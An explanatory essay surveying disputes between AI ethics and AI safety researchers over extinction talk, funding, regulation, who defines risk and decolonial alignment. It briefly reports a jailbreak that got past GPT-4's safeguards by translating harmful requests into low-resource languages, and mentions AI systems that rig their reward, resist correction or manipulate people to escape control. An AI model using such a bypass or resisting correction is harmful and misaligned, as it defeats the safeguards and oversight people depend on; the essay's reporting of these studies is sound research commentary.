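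Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes ("capability"), how likely these were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened ("impact"). If extinction talk distracts people, those who had read the extinction headlines should have rated immediate risks lower. The table shows how much the headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
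|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they were testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, and only the first result meets that standard. It goes against the claim of distraction, since people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. As expected, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3.

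The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 favours the critics but narrowly misses the threshold. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. By a rough calculation from Study 3's published figures, any true fall in that sample was probably no more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The two studies differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and every participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all the statements.

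In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the existential outcomes literally, because hardly anything could have a greater impact than the end of humanity.

Hoes put the finding cautiously when the University of Zurich announced it, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A post on LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that, because they measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, and a rating scale lets someone call every risk serious without choosing between them. In the first two studies, participants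 also ranked risks and could sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. By February 2024, the control group had also lived through almost a year of extinction warnings. If those had already changed what people cared about, showing participants five more headlines would not reveal it.

Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they warn of extinction. The researchers work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, even a campaigner who cares only about extinction has a reason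 to talk about present harms.

### News coverage

An experiment in which researchers choose the headlines cannot show which stories newspapers drop. When an editor fills the front page with stories about extinction, readers may never see an article about a faulty welfare algorithm, and so have no chance to worry about it.

Hoes and Gilardi cite a study by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins of British headlines about AI from early 2023, and say that alarmist coverage often fits existential themes. This shows that such coverage was common, but not that it replaced coverage of other harms. To test that, researchers would have to count stories about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions before and after the open letters, and estimate how many there would have been without the letters. That would be hard, because ChatGPT increased coverage of every kind. Articles about biased software could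 have increased in number but fallen as a share of the total.

Search data is the available substitute for data on what journalists covered, although it measures curiosity instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown by late 2023.

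An interview in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggests how extinction talk might draw attention away from other risks. The interviewee says that Bostrom and Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes their scenarios easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk does not necessarily lie there. Singh and Vale make a similar complaint about "sexy" risks. This explanation is plausible, but it is only an opinion about what audiences notice.

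### Research money

Critics can point to a large imbalance in funding. Gebru's institute opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. That same year, the Future of Life Institute received about $4.2 million from Musk's foundation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also gave it cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million.

However, the imbalance is evidence of diversion only if donors would otherwise have spent the money on present harms, and donors like these probably would not have. An effective altruist foundation that stopped funding AI safety would be more likely to turn to pandemics, malaria or factory farming than to algorithmic discrimination. Other donors gave more to AI ethics as public interest in AI grew. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.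 That label was broad and some of the money may not have been new, so the sum can't be compared directly with spending on safety.

Both fields were tiny compared with the industry. Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's total. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear.

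Public funding is a better place to look for diversion, because a science ministry has a fixed budget and may treat the two kinds of research as alternatives. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models, and the taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. It is unclear whether research on discrimination lost money as a result. Finding out would require grant records from before and after 2023, sorted by subject, and a reasonable guess at what officials would have funded instead. The same records could show whether researchers had changed subject to get funding, a kind of diversion that would not appear in budget totals.

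### Regulation

The critics' best evidence on regulation also comes from Britain. In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, quoted the extinction statement to the UN General Assembly and called it an "expert consensus". That month the government disbanded an independent advisory board on the ethics of data and AI without a public announcement. It hired safety researchers for its taskforce and prepared a summit at Bletchley Park that focused on the most powerful models. More than 100 organisations protested to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that companies dominated the discussion, which neglected the people these organisations represent.

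In Britain, official attention did move towards extreme risks. It is less certain how much protection people lost, because by the end of 2025 Britain had passed no general AI law against either extreme risks or present harms. In February 2025, a new government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But ministers gave crime and national security as their reasons, so the decision cannot be blamed entirely on extinction talk.

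The American record fits the claim less well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, and also required companies to report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. In California in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and digital replicas of actors but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Part of his reason, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, was that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

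The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some present uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others, such as software that screens job applicants. It also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the draft while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. His warnings may have made officials more willing to listen to him, but the company also pursued its interests through ordinary lobbying.

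None of these cases shows what legislators would have done without the warnings. A bill can fail because a committee ran out of time to consider it, and a list of enacted laws will not show that.

### Causes, motives and the burden of proof

Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction claim into an argument with two premises. The first is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. The second is that extinction talk distracts from present harm if it has these effects.

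For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. AI executives have great influence over policy, for example, but so did tobacco and oil executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Power and money explain that influence without extinction talk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", though they concede that there may be some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but of little use against a machine that escapes control.

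The verdict is fair if it means that critics have not proved their case. The evidence doesn't show that no distraction occurs, because much of it is a handful of examples from 2023 and 2024. In one, Google's chief executive called biased images from Gemini "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. This shows that companies respond to embarrassment but is weak evidence of what they tell regulators. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but a reader may want an assessment by someone with less at stake.

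Swoboda and colleagues also reject two arguments that extinction needs little attention of its own. The first is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings, such as carelessness or malice, which people have reason to correct anyway. They answer that people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The second is that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can stop, since an AI would long depend on people for electricity and chips. They reply that a superintelligence could manipulate people or break into the systems it needed, so the only promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds one. This reply assumes a machine with every relevant ability, which is part of what defenders of the extinction argument have to show. But Swoboda and colleagues have good reason to doubt the early checkpoint, since no leading laboratory joined the pause in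 2023.

Salla Westerstrand and her co-authors (2024) reach a much harsher judgement on extinction talk with the help of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He distinguished communication that aims at mutual understanding from strategic communication, in which speakers try to get their way by means other than better arguments. Someone who seeks understanding implicitly claims that a statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms of the situation. Westerstrand and her co-authors apply these three tests to the argument that a machine more intelligent than humans is possible, if not inevitable, and could cause extinction:

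- **Truth.** They think the argument wrongly assumes that physics could explain mind and intelligence. In their view, consciousness belongs to embodied beings who share a life with others, so engineers cannot assemble it from computations.
- **Truthfulness.** Some who give the warning profit from it. Altman warned of extinction while building the technology, and a product that might end the world sounds worth investing in. They admit that they cannot see into speakers' minds and that some people are sincere.
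- **Rightness.** They argue that the warnings rest on Western individualism and longtermism, although the costs of AI fall heavily on people in the Global South who share neither.

The first test does little to weaken the standard argument, which concerns what a machine can do and does not require consciousness. Westerstrand and her co-authors also accept that AI could pose an existential risk if people gave it control of nuclear weapons. The third test treats longtermism as essential, but the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough for concern. The second test is stronger, because Altman's motives are a good reason for governments to discount his advice on regulation. But those motives don't explain why Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Showing that a warning is insincere also wouldn't show that it distracts from present harms, since an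 insincere warning could fail to draw money away from them and a sincere one could do so.

### Attempts at reconciliation

Some scholars had tried to end the dispute before newspapers covered it. In "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" (2019), the historian of intelligence Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake. Methods for making present systems reliable may also help with more powerful ones, and the institutions governments build now will affect what they can control in the future. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks later gave both camps another reason to study the same harms.

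Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) made a more modest proposal, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One person might want companies to report serious AI failures because benefit claimants suffer from them, and another because small failures may give warning of a catastrophe. Both can support the same law without agreeing on which reason matters more. In October 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

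Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) recommended separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. For example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a different question from who gains when ministers talk about that risk. They warned that confusing the two could leave people unprotected against both short-term and long-term dangers.

The most detailed proposals come from Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They point out that the quarrel's vocabulary is unfair. "Near-term" suggests that discrimination will soon pass, and keeping the word "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest is not a safety matter for the person arrested. They want governments to assign different risks to different departments, and researchers to test disputed claims together. They also ask people to say publicly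 when the other side is right, because members of a group listen more readily to criticism from one of their own. The dispute was evidently bitter, since Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked nobody by name.

They think the deepest disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape control. Many AI ethics researchers consider it close to impossible in the foreseeable future, while many safety researchers expect it eventually if development continues. Compromising over vocabulary won't resolve this disagreement. The two sides also differ over values. Safety researchers tend to weigh everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize the worst off.

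Critics of efforts to reconcile AI ethics and safety researchers think these efforts treat a conflict over power as a misunderstanding between colleagues. In July 2023, Bender called talk of a "schism" between the two groups ahistorical. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers would cooperate only if safety researchers acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real, and so helps those companies keep causing harm. Safety researchers could accept that companies benefit without changing their own view of the risk. They would find it harder to accept that the talk contributes to harm, since that largely repeats the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction.

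Most of these proposals are also agreements among experts. The Stochastic Parrots reply had instead asked for a say for gig workers, artists and migrants, many of whom belong to neither camp. Bristow and colleagues partly address this by recommending citizens' assemblies and other forms of democratic oversight, although several of their examples were projects that OpenAI or Meta had funded or organised. Even a law that both camps supported would leave open some decisions that affect these people. For example, under a rule on reporting serious failures, someone would have to decide whether a wrongly refused disability payment was serious enough to report.

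## Who defines AI risk: the make-up of the field, 2021–2026

Critics claim that a small, well-funded group of similar people has made many of the decisions about which AI failures count as serious for everyone else. To support this claim, they have to show that the group is narrow and influential. It is harder to show that its narrowness has led it into error.

In December 2021, two researchers inside the field published *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They called the study of global catastrophes vital but thought that researchers did not yet have sound methods for it.

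### The techno-utopian approach

They mainly criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, the strong longtermism that Greaves and MacAskill defend, and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, however many people it takes to produce it. Anyone who holds all three views will see it as a catastrophe if humanity never develops the technology for a vast posthuman future.

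Bostrom's classification would count it as an existential catastrophe if a nuclear war soon killed everyone, but also if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree that both are existential catastrophes.

They describe the approach as an ideal type, so a writer can fit it without accepting every part. To show its dominance, they count citations. By May 2021, other works had cited Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers 1,046 times in total, and the paper by Liu and colleagues on vulnerability and exposure 24 times. The comparison is rough, since Liu's paper was only three years old and some people cite Bostrom to attack him.

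Cremer and Kemp have weaker evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey shows what most people think about extinction, and Cremer and Kemp ask for more research on that. They concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they worry that researchers rely on a single view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

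Cremer and Kemp's best example is Ord's position on AI. He considers it the greatest existential risk of the coming century, yet in *The Precipice* he recommends research on making it safe, not a halt or a delay. They suggest that he and others assume nobody can stop a technology, or want this one too much to try. They point out that governments agreed in 1976 to ban the military use of weather modification, and that research on it seems to have declined.

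Fifteen months later the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and several of the best-known signatories came from the field that Cremer and Kemp had criticised. This supports their complaint that researchers had neglected this option. It also shows that people in the field could change their minds without its membership changing first, although the release of ChatGPT had changed the circumstances by then.

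Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what it would take to survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy. One possibility was a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. He presented the tag as hypothetical, but also listed worldwide surveillance among the paper's policy implications.

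They propose fairly modest reforms. Researchers should study how humanity might die out separately from which futures are good, and should state their moral assumptions. They should also learn from disaster research, recruit people with other backgrounds and submit their policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Studying extinction separately would prevent the common mistake of reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century as the chance of extinction, as journalists often do, when it also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

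Cremer and Kemp argue that voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill a large share of them. This supports using citizens' assemblies to protect the voters themselves, but it gives voters no reason to protect people in other countries. An assembly of Americans might protect Americans well and overlook the Kenyans who label data for American companies.

### How the paper was received

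When Cremer and Kemp released the paper, they wrote that more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process, and that some reviewers had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that nobody who criticised the movement's central figures could count on its funding. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified. They also thanked effective altruists who had judged the arguments on their merits. MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry and would be glad to fund further criticism.

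This account comes from one side and names none of the people it accuses. Still, the fear makes sense even if a foundation's staff would welcome the criticism, because a researcher who depends on a single foundation risks a great deal by annoying it.

After FTX collapsed, the two discussed less centralised ways of making decisions in an interview with the podcast Critiques of EA (2023). A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum responded that the community does not own its donors' money. It does not, but donors can let others help decide how to spend it, and they have more reason to do so when funding work on everyone's survival than when funding an opera house. *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* shares some of Cremer's concerns and expresses surprise at how little effective altruists had discussed her recommendations in public.

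### How the community sustains itself

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), technology policy researcher Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the AI safety community from outside. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

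Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, where people discuss how to do the most good. This leads her to choose a career in reducing risks from AI, and she joins a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her decisions also influences companies, universities, journalists and governments.

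The same people provide this student's friendships, career advice and much of her evidence, so she has few chances to meet a well-informed person who disagrees, even though nobody deceives her.

Prize competitions show both this culture's openness to criticism and the limits of that openness. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. Few foundations pay people to prove them wrong, but entrants had to argue about probabilities the fund had chosen, so a critic who thought it was asking the wrong question had little chance of winning.

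*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues and notes that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

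Physicists and economists also have jargon, prizes and close networks. AI safety is more unusual in how few donors it has had and in how closely its members' moral purpose is tied to their factual claims. Someone who has given up another career to prevent extinction will find it painful to conclude that the danger is small. This is a reason to check the community's claims especially carefully, though people who have built careers on criticising those claims are similarly tempted to hold on to their views.

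### Members and money

Survey data from within effective altruism support the claim that the movement is demographically narrow. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 3,500 effective altruists. Roughly two-thirds were men and three-quarters were White. These figures are only a guide to AI safety, since many effective altruists do not work on AI. A fair comparison would also include computing, the already unrepresentative profession that AI safety draws on. Women earn less than a quarter of American bachelor's degrees in computer science.

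Cremer and Kemp calculated from Open Philanthropy's public grants database that, by 1 December 2021, the foundation had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophes. Some of the AI money went to work on risks that were not existential. The foundation had also given more than $14 million to the institute where Cremer worked. Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supplied most of the foundation's money.

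Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and much larger organisations now also fund work on AI risk. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without saying at the time how it would divide the sum. If 1 per cent went to resilience, that $250 million would exceed the total Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risks by the end of 2021. Also in 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners including Amazon and Anthropic.

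Critics of AI safety's donors may therefore need to reconsider whom they criticise. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), who edited the journal issue that carried the study by Ahmed and colleagues, had already made a broader criticism in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"*. They argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. If they are right, researchers who study discrimination with a grant from a technology company are under similar pressure.

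### A broader field in the journals

Published papers give a different picture of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined which dangers AI safety researchers study. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal.

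The search produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential works and following citations. After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They then labelled each paper by hand and sorted the dangers into eight types, listed here with the most common first:

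1. Noise and outliers, where errors or odd cases in the data mislead a system.
2. Lack of monitoring, where people cannot see how a system works or whether it breaks a rule.
3. Misspecification, where designers misjudge what a system needs to do.
4. Lack of control, where a system's goals differ from what people want.
5. Unsafe exploration, where a system that learns by trial and error does damage along the way.
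6. Adversarial attacks, where someone tampers with data to fool a system.
7. Changing conditions, where the world no longer resembles the training data.
8. Undesirable behaviour, where a system rigs its own reward or resists correction.

The few papers that directly discuss extinction fall in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of engineers who made aircraft and power stations safe, and that people who doubt the extinction argument also belong in the field. They say they do not want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

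Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method partly determines this result. A search for the word "robust" will find a paper on making a classifier robust to mislabelled photographs, even if the statistician who wrote it never thought of it as AI safety. The review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as they acknowledge, although much of the work on extinction appears there. It found preprints only by following citations. Worries about losing control also appear outside the last group, since the fourth includes systems whose goals diverge from human preferences.

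The review therefore does not contradict the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes a community that advises governments rather than the literature the review covers. A well-connected adviser may influence a minister more than a large number of papers on noisy data.

Even the broader field is narrower than critics in AI ethics want. The search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "labour", so a paper on discrimination could appear only if it used other words from the list. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under their definition, a study of racist lending software is as much a part of AI safety as a study of a machine that resists shutdown. They also object to treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. An engineering approach does suit some harms badly, because software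 that tracks dissidents does harm by working as its makers intended.

### Seats for the South

In "At the Tensions of South and North" (2022), Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, examined who takes part in governing AI. She warned of a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people from the Global South while the structures that harm them remain. She wanted Southern participants to challenge rules that exclude them, interpret risks in light of local history and propose other ways of governing AI.

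In September 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI examined seven major international initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none.

The AI summits were somewhat more open. Twenty-eight countries signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Kenya was the only African member of the ten that formed a network of AI safety institutes a year later. India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 and hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, the first held in the Global South. The New Delhi organisers chose the themes "People, Planet and Progress" and assigned one of seven working groups to safe and trusted AI.

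This change of agenda suggests that the host influences what a summit covers. But the Paris summit had already moved away from extreme risks under French leadership, so the South was not solely responsible for the change.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 30. Eight of the ten people in the secretariat that ran the project worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the other two worked at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The report's 19 civil society reviewers came mostly from rich countries, with exceptions such as the Certa Foundation in Rwanda. The industry reviewers included Lelapa AI from South Africa and Zhipu from China, alongside Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.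 The second edition, published in February 2026, again used a panel of government nominees.

The first edition covered bias, lost jobs, environmental damage and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, as well as loss of control. A panel with some members from the Global South accepted this broad list of risks, although the text does not show who asked for which ones. Nominees also represent governments. A Kenyan official, for example, may know little about the moderators who sued over their injuries, and may be keen to attract the companies that employed them.

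The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

### What a narrow group can miss

None of this shows that the narrow group is wrong. The best argument that membership affects accuracy comes from standpoint theory. It builds on the thesis of situated knowledge by adding that people with less power often notice things the powerful overlook. Sandra Harding, the American philosopher of science who did most to develop the theory, argued that researchers become more objective when their questions start from the lives of people with less power.

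Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs' highest error rates were 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The companies' engineers could have run the same test, but apparently none thought it necessary.

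The argument also applies to the dangers that safety researchers fear most. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to GPT-4. By trying several such languages, they got past its safeguards for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with about 1 per cent in English. Someone looking for instructions for a weapon could have used the same method, and a safety team with more Zulu speakers might have found it sooner.

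In both cases, researchers overlooked a real hazard because of who was missing. The argument supports adding risks to the list, but it is much weaker as a reason to dismiss a hazard that the narrow group has noticed, and it gives no particular reason to remove extinction. Once Buolamwini and Gebru had published their results, people in any position could check them.

Cremer and Kemp rely on a more general argument from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In Hong and Page's computer model, agents search for the highest number on a ring, each with its own rule about where to look next. A random group often beats a group of the best individual searchers, because the best ones use similar rules and get stuck in the same places. Cremer and Kemp conclude that gains from diversity outweigh gains from individual accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because the agents in the model all recognise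 a higher number when one finds it, whereas people who disagree about extinction often cannot agree on what would count as a better answer. The model is also about varied methods, so bringing in people from ten countries might add little if they all took the same course.

After FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself. Professional investors with no tie to effective altruism, including a Canadian pension fund, also lost money in FTX, so the collapse is weak evidence of a blind spot particular to effective altruists.

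### Concern outside the West

Defenders reply that people outside their circle also fear AI. The fear is certainly older than their circle. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" closer. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 5 per cent. Most people invited did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer, but the sample reached far beyond effective altruism.

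Opinion polls show that general concern about AI does not divide between the global North and South. In a 2019 poll covering 142 countries, about half the respondents in Latin America and in North America expected AI to do mostly harm over the next twenty years, but only about one in ten in East Asia did. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that roughly half of adults in Brazil, the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. These polls did not ask about extinction, and respondents may have been concerned about other harms, such as losing their jobs.

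Some Chinese scientists have also warned of extreme risks from AI. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. He and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that May. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

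The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents the field as driven by a self-perpetuating sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. That describes politicians and companies that cite China as a reason to race, but it is a poor fit for the scientists who went to Beijing.

However, a Western AI safety nonprofit helped to organise the Beijing meeting, and some of the Chinese participants had long read the same books as their hosts, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence of danger. It does count against the idea that only affluent White men could find the danger convincing. But these scientists are an elite in their own country, and China is one of the two leading AI powers, so their views are weak evidence of what people in Kenya or Bolivia fear.

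## Decolonial and Indigenous proposals for AI, and objections to them, 2018–2026

Seats on advisory panels give people from the Global South a say in governing AI, but don't settle what they should ask for. Since 2018, Indigenous and decolonial scholars have suggested changing whose values AI systems follow and who controls the data, and some want communities to be free to do without AI. Few of these scholars offer a rival plan for preventing extinction.

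### Varshney's case against standard alignment

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), by IBM engineer Kush Varshney, contains the most technically detailed proposal. Varshney uses "alignment" to mean teaching a language model to behave according to desired values. Safety researchers usually add that the model should keep doing so however capable it becomes.

Earlier decolonial work on AI had concentrated on matters such as labour, data extraction and surveillance. Varshney adds moral absolutism, the belief that one's own ethics are correct for everyone. Colonial rulers often tried to replace the morals of the people they ruled, and he thinks companies that train language models now do the same. He makes three charges:

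1. Many companies sell access to a model but keep the model itself. A hospital in Nairobi that builds on it has to accept the company's ideas of right and wrong.
2. The companies start from Western moral philosophy, which looks for rules, outcomes or virtues that are right everywhere. Workers who rate a model's answers must apply the company's standards or risk losing their pay. Anthropic has a model judge answers against a written "constitution" that draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
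3. The companies express values as explicit instructions, although many societies have taught morals through stories, sculpture or dance.

The first charge is a little too broad, since OpenAI had let customers retrain one of its models since August 2023, though only on OpenAI's servers and terms. The second is right about who writes the rules but overstates how Western they are. Historians usually credit Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although most of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the text. Anthropic's constitution also told the model to avoid answers that would offend non-Western audiences, but the company wrote that instruction in San Francisco, and people in Nairobi had no power to amend it.

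### Many moral systems in one model

Varshney takes his alternative from Hinduism, the religion he grew up in, which has no single founder, book or creed. Hindu thinkers distinguish common duties (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*), such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, from the duties of a particular person in a particular situation (*viśeṣa-dharma*). A soldier may believe in non-violence but still kill enemies in battle, and a doctor may value truth but lie to spare a patient a shock. People learn these duties largely from stories. A man in a dispute with his father can look in the epics for a father and son in a similar position.

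Varshney concludes from this that a decolonial method would need to let developers adapt the model, take its values from the communities that will use it, and let those communities express their values in forms other than commands. He adds that communities must be able to afford to adapt the model, since free access is otherwise worth little to them, and illustrates this with a story from the *Mahābhārata*. Ekalavya, a boy from a tribal people, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of the royal instructor who refused to teach him. When the instructor finds out, he demands Ekalavya's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned.

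To keep the cost down, Varshney recommends low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weights. LoRA leaves each original table W unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, retraining it fully means adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, engineers adjust 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The correction, often called an adapter, can be stored separately and switched on when needed.

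The whole system would work like this:

1. A community records its values in whatever form it uses.
2. Engineers turn that material into training data and produce an adapter.
3. An open library holds the adapters, and anyone can revise them.
4. When someone asks a question, a separate program, the orchestrator, considers the question and a description of the social setting, then applies one or more adapters.
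5. The orchestrator learns through a "contextual bandit", an algorithm that tries different options, receives a score for each result and comes to favour those that scored well in similar situations.

Part of this already exists. Jacaranda Health, which works on maternal health in East Africa, trained Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Kiswahili and taught the resulting model, UlizaLlama, to answer questions on health and farming. A developer who accepted Varshney's argument would publish a model's weights so that others could adapt it in the same way. A regulator could pay for the library and require public services to use models that their users can adapt.

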